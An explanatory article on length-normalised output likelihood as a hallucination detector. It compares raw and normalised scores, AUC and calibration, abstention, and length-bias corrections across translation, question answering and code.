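# Length-normalised output likelihood as a hallucination detector, and the AUC evidence for abstaining when it is low

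## What does it mean to detect a hallucination from the model's own probabilities?

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each pick has a probability. Length-normalised output likelihood averages over these picks to give a single figure for how probable the whole answer was according to the model. Many researchers and engineers treat a low figure as a sign of hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no support in the source text it should follow. If low figures do go with hallucinations, a system can use them to flag doubtful passages or to say "I don't know" instead of answering. Researchers usually use a statistic called AUC to express how well the figure separates bad answers from good ones.

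### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe as "words or word-pieces" in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.95, with the other 0.05 spread over many thousands of alternatives. A rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

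The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is inconveniently small for a paragraph, so researchers usually work with logarithms. The log-probability of a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, about -0.1 for a probability of 0.9, -0.7 for 0.5, and -4.6 for 0.01. Normalised likelihood is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. Averaging keeps a long answer from scoring badly just because it is long. An average of -0.1 means that the tokens had a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.90.

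A model's probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. Training made "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is", and the likely continuation is also the correct one because most of the training text was right about France. Likely continuations may not be as reliably correct for an obscure protein or a minor politician.

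The score is attractive because it takes little extra computation. A model has to compute these probabilities to generate text, so anyone who runs the model already has them. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, a study of machine translation, call the score a by-product of generating the translation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, say that token and sequence probabilities are the only expression of a model's confidence that exists by construction. A model has to be prompted to state a percentage ("I am 80% sure"), and someone has to interpret its hedging. Methods that compare several answers to the same question take more computation, and Farquhar and colleagues generated ten answers per question for theirs.

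The probabilities can also be recovered after the model has generated an answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, wanted scores for answers that human annotators had already checked, but the dataset contained only the text. They ran each answer back through the model that had generated it and recorded the probability of each token. This takes one pass through the model per answer and requires the model's weights.

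Whoever runs a model can calculate its length-normalised likelihood with almost no extra computation, but outside developers need the company's interface to return the log-probabilities, and some interfaces don't. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, along with up to five alternatives at each position. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities, Google provides only the top 20 and OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models. However, a user's bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, shows GPT-5.1 returning them with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, a user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

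### Two kinds of hallucination

Whether an answer is a hallucination depends on what we check it against. In translation and summarisation, the output should be faithful to a source text. In one example from Guerreiro and colleagues' data, the system translates a German complaint that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, into an English sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. Guerreiro and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the output is detached from its source, even if such a hotel exists. They classify a mistranslated name as an error, possibly a serious one, but not a hallucination.

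The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes *faithfulness* hallucinations, which drift from the input, from *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts. When someone asks a model a question without providing a source, the answer can only be checked against real-world facts.

An answer can be true without being faithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. If a user asks where the games were held according to the document, and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful. A summary that repeated the Cape Town claim would be faithful to the document, even though the claim is false.

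Bang and colleagues would separate hallucination from factual error. On their account, a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data, and being out of date is a separate failing. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer is wrong, but it is still consistent with the training data. A description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist is a hallucination by their standard, since nothing in the training data supports it. The distinction makes some sense for a detector built on probabilities, because those probabilities come from the training data and the prompt, and neither could show that the world has since changed. Still, many tests on factual questions compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and so count both failings as errors. "Hallucination" in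 the broad sense covers both falsehood and lack of support. Its opposite is grounded content, meaning output supported by the supplied source or, where there is no source, by the facts.

A second distinction, between arbitrary and consistent errors, is independent of the first and matters more for the score. Farquhar and colleagues describe asking a model for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Given the same question, the model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They call a wrong answer a confabulation if it is also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed may produce a different answer. They distinguish confabulations from cases where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data repeat a common misconception.

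Tan, Sun and colleagues turned this contrast into a test in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They took a model's greedy answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if they didn't. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

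A likelihood score should detect false answers that vary between samples more easily than ones the model repeats consistently. If a model splits its probability between two drug targets, whichever it writes will contain at least one token with a middling probability. A model that produces the same false answer 16 times out of 16 has put most of its probability on that answer, so the answer's likelihood should be high.

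### A score, a threshold and the AUC

This kind of detector needs a score for each answer and a threshold below which the system treats the answer as suspect. The likelihood supplies only the score. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice depends on how common hallucinations are and how much harm a false alarm does. Guerreiro and colleagues expected hallucinations to be very rare in their data, so they had each method flag the translations with roughly the worst 0.4% of scores, about 5,000 out of 1.3 million.

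Researchers use the AUC, also written AUROC, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of hallucinations correctly flagged against the share of sound answers wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this area to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. In hallucination detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer. Tied pairs count as half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1.

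Suppose a model gives three true answers, with normalised log-likelihoods of -0.1, -0.3 and -0.9, and two false ones, with -0.5 and -1.2. The AUC is the fraction of the six true-false pairs in which the false answer scores lower. The false answer at -1.2 scores lower than all three true ones, and the false answer at -0.5 scores lower than all but the one at -0.9. Five of the six pairs are therefore correctly ordered, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

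The AUC of 0.83 depends only on how the scores order the answers. It is not the share of answers the detector classifies correctly, which changes with the threshold. At a threshold of -0.4, the detector flags both false answers and, wrongly, the true one at -0.9, so it classifies four of the five correctly. At -0.7, it misses one false answer and still flags the true one, so it gets three right. At -1.0, it gets four right again, but its one mistake is now a missed false answer.

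The AUC also depends on which right and wrong answers are being compared. Tan and colleagues used token probabilities to score answers to science questions from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The AUC for separating correct answers from errors was 0.82 when the errors were inconsistent and 0.63 when they were self-consistent. The model and the type of score were the same in both tests, but the AUC fell more than halfway to 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

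### Ranking is not calibration

A score can rank answers well even if its values mean nothing in themselves. Doubling all five numbers in the example, so that -0.1 becomes -0.2, keeps every pair in the same order. More generally, *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged.

Calibration is a different property from the one AUC measures. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model which always reports 0.7, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for telling its good answers from its bad ones, because every true answer ties with every false one, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Scores can also have a perfect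 AUC and be badly calibrated. If every true answer scored 0.02 and every false one 0.01, the AUC would be 1, but the true answers' scores would be far too low as probabilities of being correct.

There is some disagreement over whether to judge a confidence signal by its calibration or by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC less interpretable and less useful in deployment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUC because some confidence signals rank answers well even when their values are badly calibrated. AUC seems the better measure for normalised likelihood. An average log-probability of -0.5 per token is not an estimate of the chance that an answer is true, so it makes little sense to judge it as one, and a system that only has to decide which answers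 to withhold needs a ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) made the same point about image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, observing that a coherent ranking is enough to reject doubtful cases. An operator still needs a sample of answers already marked right or wrong to choose the threshold.

### Withholding an answer

Geifman and El-Yaniv also provide terms for describing a system that answers only some questions. Abstention means withholding an answer, or returning "don't know", when the score falls below the threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

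In the example of five answers, a system that never abstains has a coverage of 100% and is wrong 40% of the time. With the threshold at -1.0, it gives four answers, one of them false, for a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 25%. At -0.4, it gives two answers, both true, but leaves three questions unanswered, including one it would have answered correctly. The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting risk against coverage for every threshold.

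The claim is that a system should withhold text with low length-normalised likelihood. It rests on an idea that Guerreiro and colleagues put as a hypothesis about translation: "when hallucinating, a model is not confident". For the claim to hold, false answers must tend to have lower normalised likelihoods than true ones, and avoiding errors by abstaining must be worth losing the correct answers that are also withheld. Neither condition is safe to assume. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty measures, many based on token probabilities, on four benchmarks and three small open models, and found that the link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

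## How is the score computed, and should it be divided by length?

Normalised likelihood divides an answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a better detector. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) measured an AUC of 0.53 when they divided by length and 0.65 when they did not, using full-sentence answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

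### The formulas

Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position $t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sequence likelihood and its logarithm are then:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_L, \qquad \log P = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t$$

The normalised likelihood, as an average log-probability or as a geometric mean, is:

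$$\frac{1}{L}\log P \qquad \text{or} \qquad P^{1/L}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P^{-1/L}$. If every token has probability 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.5 and the perplexity is 2. The average log-probability, the geometric mean and the perplexity all rank answers the same way (in reverse order for perplexity), so they have the same AUC. Some papers use "perplexity" for $-\frac{1}{L}\log P$, the logarithm of the usual quantity, which gives the same ranking.

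Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position and not only the probability of the token that the model wrote. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$ at position $t$, then

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v), \qquad \text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t$$

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Suppose the model writes a token with a probability of 0.60. If one other token has the remaining 0.40, the entropy at that position is 0.67. If forty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15, although the likelihood is still 0.60.

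$H_t$ is the average value of $-\log p_t$ over many draws of the token at that position, so mean token entropy is the expected negative average log-probability if the model redrew each token with the preceding text held fixed. Calculating it exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Anyone running an open model has these probabilities, but an interface that returns only the top few alternatives does not provide enough of them.

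If all the answers in a test have the same number of tokens, dividing by length doesn't change their ranking, so sequence likelihood and normalised likelihood have the same AUC. The dispute is only about how to compare answers of different lengths.

### What each version gets wrong

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and treat each word as one token. The model might reply "Canberra", with a probability of 0.60. Or it might reply "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the six words before the name and 0.60 for the name. The name is equally likely in both replies, but in the longer one the product of the token probabilities falls from 0.60 to 0.44, while their geometric mean rises to 0.89.

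Two more answers to similar questions show how this can distort a ranking. In the first, the model writes the same kind of seven-word sentence but gives the name a probability of only 0.30. In the second, it writes twenty words, each with a probability of 0.95, before a name with a probability of 0.90.

| Answer | Probability of the name | Sequence likelihood | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
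| Six filler words, then the name | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Six filler words, then a doubtful name | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Twenty filler words, then a firm name | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The sequence likelihood is lower for the fourth answer than for the one-word answer, even though the model is surest of the fact in the fourth. Twenty factors of 0.95 multiply to 0.36. That reduction mostly reflects the choice of words, because the model could have written "Australia's capital is" or "That would be", and each alternative takes some probability. The product is the probability of one exact string, and when the model could state a fact in many ways, the fact's probability is divided among many strings.

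The geometric mean has the opposite fault. It scores the third row's answer well above the one-word answer, although the model is only half as sure of the doubtful name as of the one word. The name is just one of seven tokens in the average, and the other six are easy words. A system that withheld every answer with a geometric mean below 0.7 would withhold the one-word answer, which is the better of the two, and give the seven-token one.

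### The case for dividing

Dividing by length came into this literature from work on translation and speech recognition. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) aimed to detect errors in both, using groups of models trained for the same task. They observed that distributions over longer sequences can have higher entropy simply because there are more steps. To compare outputs of different lengths, they replaced every uncertainty measure with its "rate", the information-theory term for the amount per symbol.

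Length normalisation is meant to correct for the sharp fall in raw likelihood as outputs get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token output has a likelihood of 0.35 and a hundred-token output has a likelihood of about 0.00003. Taking logarithms does not fix this, because the sum still becomes more negative as tokens are added. In a batch of outputs with different lengths, a detector using the raw score would mostly flag the longest ones.

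After normalisation, the score is no longer a probability. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among four possible answers of two tokens each. Each answer has a likelihood of 0.25, and the four add up to 1. The geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.5 each and add up to 2. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) note in *MARS* that the normalised score does not correspond to a probability distribution, and that researchers have nevertheless put it into formulas designed for probabilities. This seems a minor problem for a detector that only ranks answers, but it matters more for anyone who wants to derive the score from a theory of uncertainty.

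Translation also provides the best experimental evidence for dividing by length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters translate eight sets of sentences into English. They graded the translations with automatic quality models and tested how well each score ranked them. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, starts from a curve showing how the average quality of the remaining outputs changes as a system rejects the ones with the worst scores. The ratio is the improvement over random rejection as a share of the improvement from a perfect ranking, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

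Across the 24 combinations of model and dataset, their figures average 0.42 for the normalised likelihood and 0.35 for the raw likelihood when a quality model called COMET grades the translations. The gaps are wider with two other quality models (0.34 against 0.25, and 0.41 against 0.20). These tests concern translation quality in general, and only some bad translations are hallucinations.

### The case for the raw likelihood

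Aichberger and colleagues argue that the raw likelihood of the most probable answer is the principled measure and that dividing it by length is a harmful heuristic. Their argument starts from scoring rules, which penalise a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average penalty than the true probabilities. Any proper rule gives a measure of uncertainty, which is the expected penalty.

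To apply this to a language model, Aichberger and colleagues draw answers from the model and imagine scoring them against the true distribution of language. That distribution is unknown, so they average over all the models that the training data make plausible. One part of the expected penalty then comes from the spread of the model's own answers, and the other from its disagreement with the other plausible models. Calculating the second part would mean considering every possible setting of billions of parameters, so they drop it, as most earlier work does.

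What remains depends on the choice of scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an answer $y'$ is $-\log P(y')$, and the expected penalty is the entropy of the distribution over all possible answers. Nobody can list all possible answers, so methods that follow this route sample several and estimate the entropy from them. The zero-one rule is much simpler. Its penalty is 0 if $y'$ is the most probable answer and 1 if it is any other. The model produces its most probable answer, $y^*$, with probability $P(y^*)$, so the expected penalty is

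$$1 - P(y^*)$$

If a model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its uncertainty under the zero-one rule is $1 - P(y^*) = 0.4$, where $y^*$ is the most likely answer. Under the logarithmic rule it is 0.90, which depends on all three probabilities. The zero-one rule requires only the likelihood of $y^*$, and its formula does not divide by length. Replacing $1 - P(y^*)$ with $-\log P(y^*)$ keeps the answers in the same order and is easier to compute.

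The model still has to find its most probable answer. With a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand tokens, it cannot check every sequence, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead and call the result G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \max_{v}\, p_t(v)$$

This is the ordinary sequence log-likelihood of the greedy answer with its sign changed. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely sequence. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A has two equally likely endings while B has only one, greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.3, even though the answer starting with B has probability 0.4. In a simulation with 2,000 artificial distributions over four-token sequences, greedy decoding nevertheless gave accurate estimates with high probability. On real questions, a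 wider search that kept five candidate answers at each step did not significantly improve the AUC. Scoring a randomly sampled answer was significantly worse than scoring the greedy one.

The derivation has two gaps as an argument about hallucination. First, $P(y^*)$ is the probability of a string, but someone checking facts would want the probability of the most likely *meaning*, summed over all the ways to phrase it. The two are nearly the same for one-word answers but can be far apart for full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues also define the probability of a meaning, but estimating it requires several samples. Second, they drop the part of the uncertainty that is due to the model's own lack of knowledge, so the measure misses self-consistent errors.

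The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theory. Aichberger and colleagues used six models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The questions came from two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and from SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems. The models answered once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer or, in a second marking, if Llama 3.1 70B judged it correct. The researchers used only the judge for full sentences. This makes 18 combinations of model, answer format and marking method, and the raw likelihood had the higher AUC in all 18. The averages over the six models are:

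| Answers and marking | AUC, normalised | AUC, raw | Smallest and largest gain from not dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.004 to 0.015 |
| Short phrases, judge model | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| Full sentences, judge model | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.023 to 0.120 |

The difference is consistent for short phrases but too small to matter much in practice. It is large for full sentences, where the normalised score is barely better than guessing. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Most tokens have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right, so averaging reduces the weight of the few improbable tokens that carry the information, as in the third row of the Canberra example. But the raw score's AUC of 0.62 is not good either. On full sentences from the instruction-following Llama 70B, the largest model tested and the one most like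 a commercial assistant, the raw score reached only 0.56 and the normalised score 0.54. Some of the raw score's advantage may also come from length itself, if longer answers are more often wrong or the judge more often marks them wrong.

G-NLL also outperformed entropy measures that used ten sampled answers per question. Its average AUC over the 18 combinations was 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of those measures, and it came first in 13. However, dividing by length raised the average AUC of plain entropy from 0.677 to 0.689 and that of semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, from 0.690 to 0.703. The finding that division hurts the likelihood of a single greedy answer therefore does not apply to every score built from token probabilities. A likely reason is that ten samples for one question can vary in length, so the long ones dominate the estimate without division.

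Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, extended the comparison beyond question answering. This is not an independent replication, because they come from the same laboratory and three of the four also created G-NLL. But the study avoids a weakness of the earlier test by including some tasks that can be marked exactly. Unit tests decided whether code worked, and a program checked whether a text met stated constraints. Ielanskyi and colleagues found dividing by length harmful in practically every setting except a test in which they shuffled the words of a source passage and checked whether the uncertainty score rose with the amount of shuffling. G-NLL did fairly well on the longer outputs in the code task, so the raw score can be useful beyond answers of a few words.

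Dividing by length hurts on code and helps on translation, probably in part because the two are marked differently. A program with one wrong token may fail its tests, and every extra token is another chance to fail. A product suits this right-or-wrong marking, because if each $p_t$ were the chance that token $t$ is right, and these chances were independent, the product would be the chance that the whole output is right. A translation is graded on its overall quality, and an average suits that better because one bad word in a long sentence lowers the grade only a little.

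### Both versions drift with length

Dividing by length is meant to remove the score's trend with length, except where quality itself changes with length. Vashurin and colleagues tested whether it does by fitting a straight line to each score as a function of output length. On translation, the negative log-likelihood rose with length in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, as expected. The normalised version fell with length in all 24, and significantly so in 22. Mean token entropy also fell in all 24, usually more steeply. So a long translation tends to look too unreliable on the raw score and too reliable on the other two.

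The drift after dividing was smaller on translation. On the researchers' normalised scales, the slopes ran from 0.20 to 0.63 for the raw score and from almost zero to -0.18 for the length-normalised score. On XSum, a summarisation dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, dividing replaced a mild bias with a stronger one in the other direction. The slope went from 0.14 to -0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.05 to -0.30 for Gemma 2 9B.

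The Canberra example suggests that this happens because extra words are often easy to predict from the words before them. If longer outputs contain a larger share of these predictable tokens, their average log-probability will be higher even when the model is no more confident in the content.

Vashurin and colleagues correct the drift with a regression. They collect outputs from the model on the task in question and fit a line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length $L$. They then replace each output's score with the amount by which it exceeds the prediction:

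$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

Suppose the line predicts a negative average log-probability of 0.30 for 10-token outputs and 0.20 for 50-token outputs. If a 10-token output scores 0.28 and a 50-token output scores 0.25, the long one looks safer before the correction. Subtracting the predicted values changes the scores to -0.02 and +0.05, so the short one now looks safer, because the long one's score is higher than the line predicts for its length.

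This version needs no information about which outputs are good. It assumes, though, that quality has no trend with length, and would wrongly remove such a trend if there were one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, and on XSum longer summaries were slightly more consistent with the article. For these tasks the researchers fit a second line, which predicts quality from length, and subtract its prediction too:

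$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta) - (\delta L + \gamma)$$

If quality falls with length, the last term raises the uncertainty of long outputs. Fitting the second line requires a set of outputs with quality labels, but the system can then score new outputs without labels.

They use the label-free version for translation because they take translation quality to be largely independent of length. Their regressions only partly support this. Of the 72 slopes they report for translation quality against length, 45 are statistically significant, although most are small. For one German-to-English set, COMET's grades for Llama's translations fell with length at a slope of -0.18, while the slope of the normalised likelihood, which the correction removes, was only -0.05. An operator with some graded translations would do well to check the assumption before using this version.

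Even so, the correction usually helped. When COMET was used to measure translation quality, the correction raised the prediction-rejection ratio by an average of 0.09 for the raw likelihood, 0.05 for the normalised likelihood and 0.08 for mean token entropy. On XSum the gains were between 0.01 and 0.03. Fitting curves instead of straight lines brought no consistent further improvement. The prediction-rejection ratio is on a different scale from AUC, so these gains aren't directly comparable with the differences that Aichberger and colleagues found.

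The results on mathematics suggest that the raw score detected errors partly through length, since it rose with length and longer solutions were more often wrong. Before the correction, the raw score had a slightly higher ratio than the normalised one, 0.32 against 0.30 for Llama and 0.30 against 0.25 for Gemma. The correction barely improved the raw score's ratio. It gave the normalised score the right amount of dependence on length, which raised its ratio above the raw score's, to 0.38 for Llama and 0.36 for Gemma.

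### Giving more weight to the words that matter

A correction for length treats two sentences of seven words alike, wherever the doubtful word falls. Bakman and colleagues attack the dilution directly by giving more weight to the tokens that answer the question. For "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", only "Mars" does so. Their score, Meaning-Aware Response Scoring or MARS, raises each token probability to its own power:

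$$\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t^{\,w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

The importance values $u_t$ add up to 1 over the answer, so the weights do too. Half of the total weight is always spread evenly across the tokens, and the other half goes to the tokens with high importance. If every $u_t$ were $1/L$, the score would be the ordinary geometric mean.

Bakman and colleagues measure a phrase's importance by removing it from the answer and checking whether the shortened answer still matches the original. The check uses a second model, which other researchers had trained to grade answers to questions. If the match fails without "Mars", "Mars" is important. Tokens within a phrase share its importance equally, so "William" and "Shakespeare" get the same weight. Checking every phrase would take many model runs, so they trained a small model with 110 million parameters to identify the phrases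 and estimate their importance in a single pass.

If the name gets all the importance in the four answers about capitals, MARS gives 0.60 to the one-word answer, 0.73 to the sentence whose name is equally probable, 0.49 to the sentence with a low-probability name, and 0.92 to the long sentence with a high-probability name. The answer with the least probable name now ranks last and the one with the most probable name ranks first, which neither the product nor the geometric mean achieved. The filler still has some effect, since the first two scores differ although the name has the same probability in both answers.

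*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) introduced a similar method, SAR, which gives more weight to the uncertainty of the most relevant tokens. A second step compares several sampled answers and raises the probability of those that agree in meaning with the others, so the full method loses the advantage of needing only one answer.

Bakman and colleagues report that replacing the normalised likelihood with MARS improved uncertainty scores across three question-answering datasets and five models. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, still uses MARS to measure uncertainty. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found that adjusting token probabilities for meaning was counterproductive in most of their settings. In their question-answering tests, the token-level version of SAR was among the three best methods in only 6% of cases, compared with 12.5% for perplexity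 and 37.5% for G-NLL. Weighting seems right in a constructed example where someone has already identified the important word, but in practice a second model has to identify it. Because these results conflict, it is hard to recommend weighting without testing it on the task at hand.

### Which version for which task

Dividing by length hardly matters for factual questions with answers of a few words, and the raw likelihood of the greedy answer is a sensible default. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), who present *UMPIRE*, a confidence method for models that take images, audio and video as well as text, also recommend the raw probability for short answers.

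If a system needs to reply in full sentences, it may be better to score a short answer than to change the formula. In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, which used the same judge model for both, the raw likelihood had an average AUC of 0.72 on short phrases and 0.62 on sentences. A developer could have the model produce a short answer, score that, and then write the sentence. If only the sentence is available, the raw likelihood is a better choice than the length-normalised one, but it is still a poor detector.

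For translation, the normalised likelihood is the better choice, with the regression correction if the operator can collect enough outputs to fit it. Mean token entropy works even better if the full token distributions are available. Its prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over the 24 combinations of model and dataset and graded by COMET, was 0.43 before the correction and 0.52 after it. For summaries, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either version of the likelihood. On XSum, the raw and normalised likelihoods had ratios of 0.33 and 0.37 with Llama, and both had 0.35 with Gemma. For code that has to pass tests, the raw likelihood has performed better.

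Long chains of reasoning are the hardest case. Lau and colleagues use $1 - P$ directly, which is practically 1 for outputs averaging 1,740 tokens, whatever the model's confidence. They recommend either using the geometric mean or scoring only a limited span, such as the final answer.

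## Why would a false answer be less probable, and when is it not?

Training pushes a language model to spread its probability over many candidates when it has no firm evidence for one of them, so an invented answer should tend to have a low likelihood. This argument works well for isolated facts such as birthdays, but fails for falsehoods that the training text repeats. It also applies less clearly to models trained further to follow instructions or earn rewards.

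### Why a guess should score low

Developers first train a model to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position, the penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose a model must predict the birthday of someone absent from its training text. If it gives each of 365 dates the same probability, its average penalty is $\log 365$, or 5.90. If it puts 0.9 on one date and divides the rest among the others, the average penalty rises to 8.18, because the favoured date is almost always wrong. The even spread is therefore better. For Einstein's birthday, which many texts mention, the best prediction puts nearly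 all the probability on one date.

A model that has spread its probability evenly over the days of the year still has to write something when a user asks for someone's birthday, and any date it gives has a probability of about 1/365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

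The signal is still visible after averaging over a short sentence. Suppose the model writes nine tokens. Seven have a probability of 0.95 each, and the two that make up the date have a joint probability of 1/365. The geometric mean of the per-token probability is 0.50, compared with 0.96 if the model is certain of the date.

Longer false answers are harder to detect by their likelihood. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it made up "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". A false title could begin in many ways, but "Machine Learning" is easy to predict after "Other Topics in", so the later words of an invented title can be as probable as those of a real one.

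Some direct evidence for the argument comes from very simple perceptual and memory-based decisions. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and found that the gap between the logits of the possible answers behaved as confidence should under statistical decision theory. The experiments varied the evidence and its reliability together, so it remains unclear whether the gap reflects the chance of being right or only the strength of the evidence.

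### A theorem about errors and probabilities

Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that connects a model's error rate to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones. They divide all plausible responses into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to responses in $E$.

They then use the model as a classifier. Half of the test examples are valid responses from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$, each with the same chance. The classifier accepts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), then

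$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often training text and the model's output fall above the threshold. If 70% of training examples do and 75% of the model's responses do, $\delta$ is 0.05. With many prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

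The bound follows from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, each of those has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If it rejects a fifth of the valid examples, then a fifth of training text falls at or below the $1/|E|$ threshold, and so does a fifth of the model's output, give or take $\delta$. Valid responses in that low-probability part each have a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of all output, and the rest of that part must be errors.

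For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. If the training text always gives the date, $\delta$ is zero and the lower bound on the model's error rate is $1 - 2/364$, or 0.995. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

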